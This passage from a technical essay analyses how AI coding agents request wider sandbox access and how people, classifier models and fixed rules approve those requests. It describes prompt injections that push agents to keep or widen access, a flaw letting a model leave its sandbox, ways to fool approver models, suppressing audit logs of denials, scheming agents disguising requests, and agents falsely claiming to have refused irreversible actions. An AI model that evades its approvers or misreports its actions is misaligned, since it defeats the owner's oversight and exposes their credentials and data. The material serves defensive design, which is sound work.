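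Suppose the agent with the missing package is now allowed to read and write the project and connect to one registry. It starts a subagent to find which source files use the package, a job that only requires reading. The harness creates a process for the subagent and applies a ruleset that denies writing and network connections before letting the subagent run commands.

| Action by the subagent | Parent's limits | Child's ruleset | Result | Result if the child's ruleset allowed everything |
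|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Allow | Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit the failing test | Allow | Deny | Refused | Allowed |
| Download from the registry | Allow | Deny | Refused | Allowed |
| Connect to another site | Deny | Deny | Refused | Refused |

In the last column, a planted instruction causes the parent to try to give the subagent unlimited access. The subagent then gets all the access the parent has, which is more than it needs, but it still can't connect to the other site.

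The parent's limit is harder to set up than the child's. Landlock can block all TCP connections and, in recent versions, all UDP traffic. But its network rules cover only ports, so Landlock alone can't limit connections to one registry. Sandlock's supervisor does this by looking up the registry's address once at the start and checking each connection against it.

The harness also has to handle open files that the child inherits. If the parent had a file open for writing, the child may inherit it still open, and Landlock won't check it again. Sandlock closes inherited files before it runs a command. Landlock also limits a process to 16 layers, including inherited ones. In a long chain of subagents, the request to add another layer could fail, and a harness that ignored the error would start the next subagent with its parent's full access.

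Only a process's descendants inherit its Landlock layers. If the subagent is a second conversation inside the same harness, there is no new process to inherit them, so the harness has to apply the narrower ruleset to each command it runs for that conversation. If the parent uses a background service to start a container, the container's processes descend from the service and don't inherit the parent's layers. Recent versions of Landlock can stop a process from contacting such services through local sockets.

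Limiting a subagent's access doesn't limit what its report contains. The subagent can include private code in the report, which the parent can then send to the registry's server. A planted instruction can also pass from a source file through the report to a parent that has more access, much as in the confused-deputy cases. *Sandlock* similarly notes that when it links separately sandboxed commands, it limits what each one can do but doesn't control the data that passes between them.

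Delegation can also leave gaps in the logs. Salaün describes an option that lets a process turn off audit messages about denials in the sandboxes nested under it. The option is meant to prevent excessive logging, but a parent agent could use it to keep a subagent's blocked attempts out of the usual log. The kernel's separate tracing facility still reports them if an administrator has turned it on.

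### If the agent never restricts itself

None of these mechanisms requires a program to make the first request. An overeager agent may never make it, an agent acting on planted text may follow an instruction to keep its access, and an agent pursuing its own goal has a strong reason to keep its access. If such an agent starts with all of the developer's access, then A₀ is everything the developer can do, and guaranteeing that access never exceeds A₀ adds no protection.

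Someone other than the agent therefore has to set A₀. The same mechanisms can set it if a different program uses them first. Salaün describes nested sandboxes in which the system's startup program restricts itself and then the user's session. The user then restricts a shell and starts an application that adds its own limits. An agent started from that shell is subject to the outer restrictions from its first instruction. Similarly, a parent program can use pledge's second list to set the promises that the next program starts with.

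The outside default also has to remain intact for the next run, which starts with a new A₀. As with Claude Code's settings file, a process that can change the saved configuration can loosen its own limits for later runs. Salaün adds that the kernel may not be able to prevent this, because it can't identify the files that affect those limits, so whoever sets A₀ has to keep the agent from writing to them.

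A default strict enough to protect the owner will also block some things the task needs, as it did with the missing package, and a request that can only reduce access can't unblock them.

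## How an agent asks to go beyond its sandbox

To install the missing package, the agent must make a widening request. Suppose the agent has access A and requests R, and the approver grants G. The agent then has A ∪ G, its previous access plus the grant, so the owner's exposure to new harm depends on what the approver includes in G. G should contain nothing outside R and nothing above the ceiling, which is the most access any request can obtain.

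### When the agent may ask

OpenAI explains that Codex's sandbox mode limits what commands can do, while a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing those limits. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the default for local work, it can edit the workspace and run routine commands there. Full-access mode removes the limits.

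Codex has three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

How much "never" permits depends on the sandbox mode. In workspace-write mode with the network off, the agent can't reach the registry, and OpenAI says it makes a best effort within the limits. It might fix the test without the package or report that it can't. OpenAI lists read-only mode with "never" for automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer a request. With full access, the installation runs without a request because there are no sandbox limits to exceed.

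"On-request" relies on the model to recognise that it needs more access. According to a comment in Codex's code, reproduced in *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics*, the harness doesn't prompt for ordinary commands in a restricted sandbox and lets the sandbox enforce the limits. The approver therefore finds out about the missing package only if the agent asks for something or the network controls raise a prompt.

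OpenAI also offers a granular policy, which keeps the prompts for some categories of request and automatically rejects the others. The categories are sandbox approvals, prompts triggered by command rules, prompts from MCP servers, requests for additional permissions, and approvals for scripts that belong to skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of job). OpenAI's example configuration rejects requests for additional permissions and skill scripts but keeps the other prompts. Because the policy sorts requests only by kind, a request to run a harmless listing command outside the sandbox falls into the same category as a request to run a deletion command there.

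### One request, step by step

Suppose Codex is in workspace-write mode with the "on-request" policy. The agent runs the package manager, which tries to contact the registry. The sandbox blocks the connection and the command fails. The harness adds the error to the prompt, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

It can be hard for an agent to tell whether the sandbox caused a failure. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the harness names the blocked host in the command's result. But programs that don't use the sandbox's proxy fail with an ordinary network error, such as a message that the host's name could not be resolved. The same message can appear when the network is down, in which case more access wouldn't help.

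*refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, a change to Codex's code, contains instructions telling the model to rerun an important command with approval if it fails because of sandboxing. The model should request approval through the tool call instead of an ordinary message, and it should consider alternatives that don't require approval. A structured request lets the harness hold the command and match the user's answer to it. If the agent asked in conversation, the harness would have to infer what the user's "yes" covered.

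The new tool call repeats the command and adds a justification and a field for the kind of access. Cunningham's *core-agent-ide/codex-rs*, a public copy of Codex's code, lists three values for this field. The default leaves the sandbox unchanged. Another requests execution outside the sandbox, and the third keeps the command sandboxed but widens the permissions for that command only.

Before running the command, the harness sends an approval request to the client, the program that displays Codex to the user. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the request can contain the command, the working directory, an optional reason from the agent and any additional permissions it requests. If the request is only for network access, the client receives the host and the protocol, and OpenAI tells developers to display those instead of relying on the command, which may mean little to the user.

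By default the user answers the request, but a separate agent can answer instead, as *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The approver can accept the command once, accept it for the session, accept it and save a rule for similar commands, decline it, or cancel. The harness then runs the command or drops it, and records the result as completed, failed or declined. An approved command can still fail, for instance because the agent got a package's name wrong.

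One approval can also unblock several commands. Codex groups simultaneous network requests by host, protocol and port, so when a user approves the installation's request to reach the registry, any other requests waiting for the same destination go through too. A request to a different port on the same host needs separate approval.

The harness must also preserve any limits that still apply when it reruns a command. In a change note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, Bolin describes an earlier version in which an approval could make Codex rerun a command but couldn't carry the sandbox configuration for the rerun. Some skill scripts could therefore run with no sandbox. Others, which had declared limited permissions, could lose those limits on the rerun or when Codex reused an approval from earlier in the session. Bolin's change lets the approval carry the configuration through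 to execution, so approving more access need not remove every limit.

### A field that starts a review and a field that takes effect

The model requests wider access by writing a value into a tool call, and the harness's code determines what that value does. The harness can hold the command and send the request to an approver, or it can run the command with the wider access immediately. The model's output may be identical in both cases, but only in the second case can the agent grant itself the access, whatever the field is called.

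Suppose an outsider controls everything the model writes, as a successful prompt injection might allow. If the field starts a review, the outsider can send misleading requests, but someone can still refuse them. If the field takes effect by itself, the outsider gets all the access the field controls, and the sandbox confines only the commands the outsider chooses to leave inside it. NIST's June 2026 advisory, *CVE-2026-42074 Detail*, describes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent distinct from Claude Code. In versions before 0.5.1, the model could take commands out of the sandbox, a flaw GitHub rated critical.

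In Claude Code, the model can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox by using a field named dangerouslyDisableSandbox. The user's settings determine whether this request starts a review. Anthropic describes the following outcomes for an interactive terminal session.

| Setting in Claude Code | What happens when the model sets the field |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept-edits mode | The user gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
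| Auto mode | A separate classifier model evaluates the command |
| Don't-ask mode | Claude Code refuses the retry |
| Bypass-permissions mode | The command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt |
| An allow rule matches the command | The command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt |
| Strict sandbox mode | Claude Code ignores the field |

A user might allow every command that begins with curl, a download tool, to avoid repeated prompts for commands the sandbox already confines. The same rule then approves a retry outside the sandbox. Formally, a fixed rule has made the decision, but the user who wrote it may never have considered that the command could run unsandboxed. Users can add another rule that requires a prompt whenever the model sets the field. This rule takes precedence over the allow rule and also works in bypass-permissions mode.

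In strict sandbox mode, which the owner selects by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false, the agent can't retry a command outside the sandbox. Commands on the owner's exclusion list still run outside it. By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, so an owner who wants it to refuse instead must also enable failIfUnavailable. The agent can still request wider access in strict mode. For example, running the installation inside the sandbox can trigger a prompt for the registry's host, and if the owner approves, the package can be installed without the retry.

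Programmers also have to distinguish the kinds of request in the harness's code. Cunningham found a function in Codex whose name suggested that it detected requests for more permissions inside the sandbox, but it also returned true for requests to leave the sandbox. A programmer who trusted the name could have treated a request to leave the sandbox as a request for access to one more folder. Several parts of the program relied on the broader behaviour. A change gave each meaning its own function and added tests, without altering what Codex does.

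An action that takes effect without review can be acceptable when the user starts it. For example, Codex's app server has a call that runs a shell command outside the sandbox with full access, and OpenAI tells developers to offer it only for commands that the user explicitly starts. It would be a serious vulnerability if the model could make the same call.

### A named resource or no sandbox

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets the agent make more kinds of requests. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the agent can ask for network access to specific hosts or to any host. It can ask to write to specific paths, or anywhere except Git's metadata, the files where the version-control system keeps its history and settings. It can also ask to run a terminal command without the sandbox. The agent has to give a reason, which appears in the approval prompt. Zed advises users to deny an overly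 broad request and tell the agent to ask for less.

In Codex, an approver can grant part of an agent's request in one step. A change by Mousseau (2026), in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/app-server-protocol*, added a tool that lets a running agent ask for additional permissions. The client returns the permissions that the approver accepts, and the agent continues with those. If the agent asks for two folders but needs only one, the approver can grant just that one.

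When a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to reach a host that isn't on the allowed list, the command waits while Claude Code prompts the user to decide. The agent doesn't need to request the host, because the prompt takes it from the attempted connection rather than from the agent's account of what it needs. In auto mode, the agent instead lists the hosts a command requires, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the command then tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code refuses the connection and names the host, and the agent can resubmit the command with that host added.

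When a request names a host, the approver can work out the worst case without understanding the command. The sandbox still confines the installation to the workspace, the registry and anything else the policy already allowed. The approver has to judge whether the registry is acceptable, and can compare it with the host the sandbox just blocked. Even if the agent gave a false reason, the grant covers only that host.

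If the agent instead asks to run the installation without the sandbox, R becomes everything the developer's account can do. The request looks the same whether the agent lacks one host, lacks one folder or is using a tool that can't work in any sandbox. The flag carries at most one bit of information, whereas naming one of 1,000 equally likely hosts carries about ten.

Without this information, the approver has to predict what the command will do. As with a test suite, the approver can learn little from the command line, and the agent's reason may be based on a mistake or a planted instruction. If the approver wrongly predicts that the command is safe, scripts in the package can read the developer's keys and send them anywhere. The approver also can't accept only part of the request, because the flag doesn't divide it into separate permissions.

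Approving a request can remove far more restrictions than the command needs removed. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's configuration files, so a Git merge that has to replace one of them fails. The agent may offer to rerun the merge outside the sandbox, and Anthropic advises users either to approve this or to run the merge themselves. Approval lifts every file and network limit for that command, even though the merge needs an exception for only one protected file.

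A request that names a specific folder can still give an agent broad access. Zed warns that if a user grants an agent write access to the home directory, the sandbox won't stop it from adding a malicious key to the folder that holds the user's remote-login keys. The sandbox is enforcing exactly what the user approved, but the prompt names only the home directory, and the user has to remember what is inside it. Zed makes an exception for Git's metadata because Git can run programs specified there. No approval lets a sandboxed command write to that metadata, not even approval to write to the whole disk.

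Hosts have a similar problem. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, since many people can publish there. By default, its proxy also decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name that the program supplies, and it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach hosts that the user never approved. At worst, approving a named host can therefore allow somewhat more harm than the name suggests, though still far less than running without a sandbox.

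### How much access, and for how long

The products differ in what an agent can request and in how long the answer lasts.

| Grant | Codex | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | Yes, separately for each port | Yes | Yes, except on Windows |
| One folder for commands to write in | Yes | The user adds it in the settings | Yes |
| One command with no sandbox | Yes | Yes, unless strict mode is on | Yes |
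| For the session | Yes | Yes, for hosts | Yes, for the current thread |
| Beyond the session | A saved rule for commands | A saved rule for a host | A saved permission |

How long access lasts matters as much as how broad it is. Suppose the illustrative chance of misuse for one host, 0.00001, applies to each command that runs while the host is open. Opening the registry only for the installation then has an expected loss of $0.50. Keeping it open for a session of 100 commands raises the expected loss to about $50, the same as opening the whole network for one command. Finishing the task is worth only $20, so the owner should approve the host for the installation but not for the session. The comparison changes if many of the commands need the registry, because asking each time interrupts the user, who may stop reading the prompts if there are too many.

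Claude Code's choices don't always follow this logic. When a user answers "Yes" to a prompt for a host, the host stays open for the rest of the session, and the other form of approval also keeps it open in future sessions. In auto mode, the classifier's approval of a host lasts only while the one command runs, which is shorter than either approval a person can give in the prompt.

A longer-lasting approval can also cover more actions. Zed's agent can ask to run one terminal command without the sandbox, and the user can answer "always". But the corresponding saved setting turns off sandboxing for all of the agent's terminal commands and removes the restrictions on its tool for fetching web pages. A user who thinks "always" applies only to the command in the prompt could allow much more than they intended.

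Codex's saved rules match commands by how they begin, and can let them run outside the sandbox, require the user's approval or forbid them. OpenAI uses such rules internally to let Codex view and list pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub without approval. These commands have a limited purpose, so running them outside the sandbox is less risky. A rule that allows a whole program allows everything the program can do, as Anthropic warns about broad exclusions for Docker. The risk is greater if the program runs a file that the agent can edit.

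Sometimes a narrow grant doesn't work. Zed can't limit network access to particular hosts on Windows, so it rejects requests for a single host and the agent has to ask for unrestricted access. On other systems, both Zed and Claude Code enforce host limits through a proxy, and a program that ignores the proxy, as many database drivers do, can't connect even after the user has approved its host. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. An agent that asks for broader access after a narrow grant may therefore be reporting a real limitation of the sandbox, but a compromised agent could give the same explanation. The approver has to know which tools the sandbox supports to check it.

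If the same need keeps recurring, it is better to change the default than to keep approving requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many mundane requests to fix the sandbox's boundary first, for example by adding narrow writable folders for temporary files. For a project that often installs packages, the owner could allow access to the package registry in advance and keep everything else blocked. The agent would then not need to ask for the registry, so a request to leave the sandbox during an installation would stand out.

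## Who decides on a request: a person, a second model or a fixed rule

Some requests will cross even a well-set boundary and need a decision. In the earlier cost model, the approver should grant a request only if uV exceeds mL. A person usually knows most about V and L, because they know why they want the job done and what else is on the machine. A second model can read the conversation and the command in seconds, which helps it estimate u and m. A fixed rule reflects only what its author knew when writing it.

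### People and approval fatigue

A person's knowledge doesn't help if they don't read the prompt. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one harmless request after another. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, since most requests probably deserve approval. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept everything they are shown.

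Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad request by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may do better on their own machines. Anthropic also used the study to justify making its automatic approver the default. Still, even if developers refused four times as often as these testers, they would approve nearly half of the dangerous commands.

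Clear prompts don't stop people from approving actions beyond the assigned task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, but participants still approved the overreaching actions 40% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants did. But about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

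Developers describe themselves as somewhat more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A dangerous request that looks routine would get little of this extra attention.

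Reviewing code carefully or knowing about security incidents doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts.

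The prompt may also leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

When an approval prompt includes the agent's reason, as it can in Codex and Zed, the agent supplies part of the evidence for granting its own request. An overeager agent's reason may be one-sided even if it is honest.

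Anthropic's internal figure is that sandboxing cuts prompts by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 prompts sees 16. In the experiment with paid testers, a cut that large would have kept the testers in the early part of the session, when they caught about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. They would still have approved about five out of six. The larger benefit is that the sandbox limits the other 84 actions whether or not anyone is paying attention.

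### A second model as approver

Codex's Auto-review replaces the person with a separate Codex agent. According to OpenAI, this agent reviews the requests that would otherwise wait for the user: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the writable folders, certain MCP and app tool calls, and visits to new websites. It does not review commands that can run inside the sandbox.

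The reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes tool outputs and the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. It can look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it assesses a request by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. For instance, it should deny requests to send secrets to untrusted destinations or weaken security settings, but it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

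When the reviewer denies a request, the agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome another way. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent could abandon legitimate work because the reviewer was slow to reply.

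The limits on denials matter because an agent that keeps rewording a denied request may eventually get it approved by mistake. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions in one of OpenAI's tests. If each reworded request were an independent try at that rate, an agent would have a 26% chance of getting at least one harmful request approved in three tries and a 64% chance in ten. Real tries are not independent, since the reviewer can see earlier parts of the conversation, but more tries still raise the chance of a mistaken approval.

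In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model called the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that simpler rules haven't already allowed, and decides whether to block them. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it withholds tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier performed worse on a test of overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't check, for example, whether the agent looked up a job it is trying to cancel or guessed.

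The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the filter flagged.

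According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. If auto mode is selected but unavailable, the session starts in manual mode. A person then still checks requests, though given the testers' results, this check may be weaker than auto mode's.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also calls its approver Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. They tested it on 6,122 labelled cases, drawn from about 12 hours of internal sessions with duplicates removed, and on synthetic cases of rarer dangers. They ran cases repeatedly because the model sometimes allowed an action on one run and blocked it on another, which usually meant that the policy was unclear. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the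 user gets a prompt if the agent still considers a blocked action justified. The agent therefore has some influence over which refusals reach a person.

### What an approval rate of 99% measures

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After a denial, Codex continued in a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

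The 99% approval rate shows how little the reviewer gets in the way, but not whether it denied the right requests. If exactly 7 of the 720 requests were harmful, a reviewer that denied only those 7 would have the same approval rate as one that approved them all and denied 7 harmless requests.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests denied | 7 | 0 |
| Harmless requests denied | 0 | 7 |
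| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Share of harmful requests stopped | 100% | 0% |

OpenAI's more formal usability test has the same limitation. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from March 2026, but users had already approved those requests. The result measures agreement with human approvers, who miss a lot. Cursor's figures also describe convenience. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in that mode have at least one interruption.

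To measure safety, a tester needs requests already known to be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run such tests, with rather different designs.

| Approver | Test cases | Dangerous cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions, such as irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
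| Codex's Auto-review | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of monitoring | 96.1% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Claude Code's classifier | The commands planted in the tester study | 89% |
| Paid testers | The same planted commands | 13.6% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the two products, because the test cases differ. The 99.3% falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. In the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer succeeds if it would reject at least one action in a run, so it gets several chances per case. OpenAI's red-teamers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

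The 52 overeager actions are the most realistic cases in the table because they came from actual sessions. The classifier missed about nine of them, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

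Even a good classifier raises many false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier, at Anthropic's rates, misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 actions, it would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 40 harmless ones. If each block produced a prompt, about five in six prompts would be false alarms, and people would soon learn to click through these too. This is a good reason to send a denial to the agent first, as all three products do, because the agent can often find another way to do the task.

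### When the requester and the reviewer make the same mistake

A reviewer helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose one planted text in 20 misleads the agent, and one in 20 would mislead the reviewer. If their mistakes are independent, one text in 400 gets past both. If the same texts mislead both, one in 20 still gets through, and the review stops none of the texts that misled the agent.

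Similar models are likely to be closer to the second case, because they have learned from similar data and may find the same false explanation convincing. In Auto-review, one Codex agent judges another and reads tool outputs, in which an attacker may have planted text. Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model judging Claude, but it never receives tool outputs. This removes one shared cause of error, but the two models can still judge alike on questions such as what counts as consent. Cursor currently uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as its reviewer, with Anthropic's Haiku as the fallback, so the agent may run on a different company's model from its reviewer, although Gomes and McPeak say they chose the reviewer for its balance of speed and judgement.

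In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in a test commissioned by Anthropic. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. About three attacks succeeded under review for every ten that succeeded without it, whereas the reviewer missed only 0.7% of the injections in OpenAI's own test. Shared mistakes could explain part of the gap, but there are other possible reasons. Auto-review examines only actions that need approval, the test used a browser integration that neither company had built, and OpenAI has since released a new version. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded even without it, so the result is strong evidence of the models' own resistance and almost no evidence of how well the classifier works.

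Adding a person doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In the tester study, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the planted commands. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Six cases are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it makes sense that commands a model finds harmless often look harmless to a person too.

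Neither kind of approver offers much protection against an agent that deliberately hides its purpose. Such an agent can write a request that looks ordinary, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need to make a request. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming (strategic deception by the model), and they recommend other kinds of monitoring for it.

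### Fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, however the request is worded. The owner can weigh the consequences once and know the worst case before the agent starts. A rule also doesn't depend on a second model, which could time out. Cursor's Allowlist mode works this way, letting a short list of trusted actions run without approval.

Fixed rules can also block necessary work. Yan had another 35 participants write a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. Their "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 actions that the task required. A rule against all deletion blocks both a deletion the user requested and one that the agent thought would be helpful. A narrower rule could allow only the first, but someone has to anticipate the case.

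Most participants avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to them at runtime, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the overreach, while the group that decided on every action blocked about 60%. The cause of the gap is unclear because the two designs differed in several ways. But the study shows that writing rules offers little protection if most of them are set to "ask".

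People who write standing rules often allow too much. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox, which in practice allows almost any program. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were equally broad. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. The user loses some predictability but regains a check that the rule had removed.

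Some protections that look like fixed rules still depend on a model. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even if the user asks, and companies can add other prohibitions. But the classifier has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so it can miss a forbidden action. A network proxy can block every unlisted host without recognising what the data is.

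### Does friction justify automatic approval?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that too many prompts make users less safe. People who tire of them switch to full access, write broad rules or approve requests they don't understand. The evidence for this is strong. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Even if people caught every dangerous command in the remaining sessions, they would catch only about 75% overall, assuming dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. The classifier stopped 89% in the tester study. So if many users switch off a strict check, it can protect less than a more lenient one that they leave on.

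However, an approver's convenience doesn't show that its decisions are correct. An approver that granted every request would cause no friction, and nobody would have a reason to switch it off. Anthropic found that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but a useless classifier that rarely interrupted anyone would produce the same result. The case for automatic approval depends on the tests with known dangerous actions, and Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of those tests on their own products.

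Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging for auto mode, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

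The switch is a large gain for users who would otherwise bypass permissions, because the reviewer stops 83% of dangerous actions. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for users who check every request carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Owners can combine approvers. Claude Code applies its fixed rules first, then the classifier, and asks the user after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process. This order reserves people's attention for a few cases, but a person can still approve an action that the earlier steps caught. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of the seven.

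If the model had refused those ten actions instead of referring them to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three of the eleven actions the task required. An owner who could lose a production database should accept that drawback. For a missing package on a disposable machine, it would be better to let the user decide, even if the user is occasionally wrong.

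## Binding an approval to one exact action

An approval protects the owner only if the action that runs is the one the approver saw. Suppose the agent with the missing package writes a short install script and the user approves it. If the agent can edit the script before it runs, or run it again next week, the approval allows actions the user didn't agree to. Reviewing the script more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because the edit or the second run happens after the user approves it.

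### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that whoever proposes a sensitive transaction neither approves it nor carries it out. If one clerk enters a payment, a second approves it and a third sends it, no clerk can steal money alone. The rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key idea to each transaction.

For agents, the rule depends on who holds the credentials. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (*Guarded Commits*, 2026) point out that the person who approved a merge on GitHub typically held the login that performed it, so the merge couldn't happen without them. Now an agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the review. Their design gives the login only to a small component that acts only with a valid approval. They add that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal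 commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass such a component.

*L3M* shows how to divide a job like installing the missing package. A fetching step, which can read only the project's public list of dependencies, downloads the packages. A builder agent then works without network access and can't run the finished program. A separate runner agent receives that program, identified by its digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes), and can't change it. The separation is incomplete because the build steps run inside the builder's sandbox.

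### From planner to auditor

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a September preprint, tests a design that puts four roles between the agent and the operating system. The install script would pass through them as follows.

The planner drafts the action as a structured request, with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. The policy gate checks these fields against its 17 rules, so it doesn't have to work out what a line of shell text would do. The design also accepts ordinary command lines, but then the gate loses this advantage.

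The gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means a person has to approve the action, and if nobody answers in time, the gate denies it. The gate also records the script's digest. Before running the script, the executor computes the digest again and checks that it matches the recorded one and that the approval is unused. If both checks pass, the executor marks the approval as used and runs the script.

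Each step adds an entry to a ledger, a log that the agent can't modify. The auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but it can't stop an action. Its reports show the owner what happened without relying on the agent's account, which can be false. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents sometimes carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends that the component that intercepts an action sign a record of the action, the policy decision and the outcome, whether or not it allowed the action.

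### Exact bytes, used once

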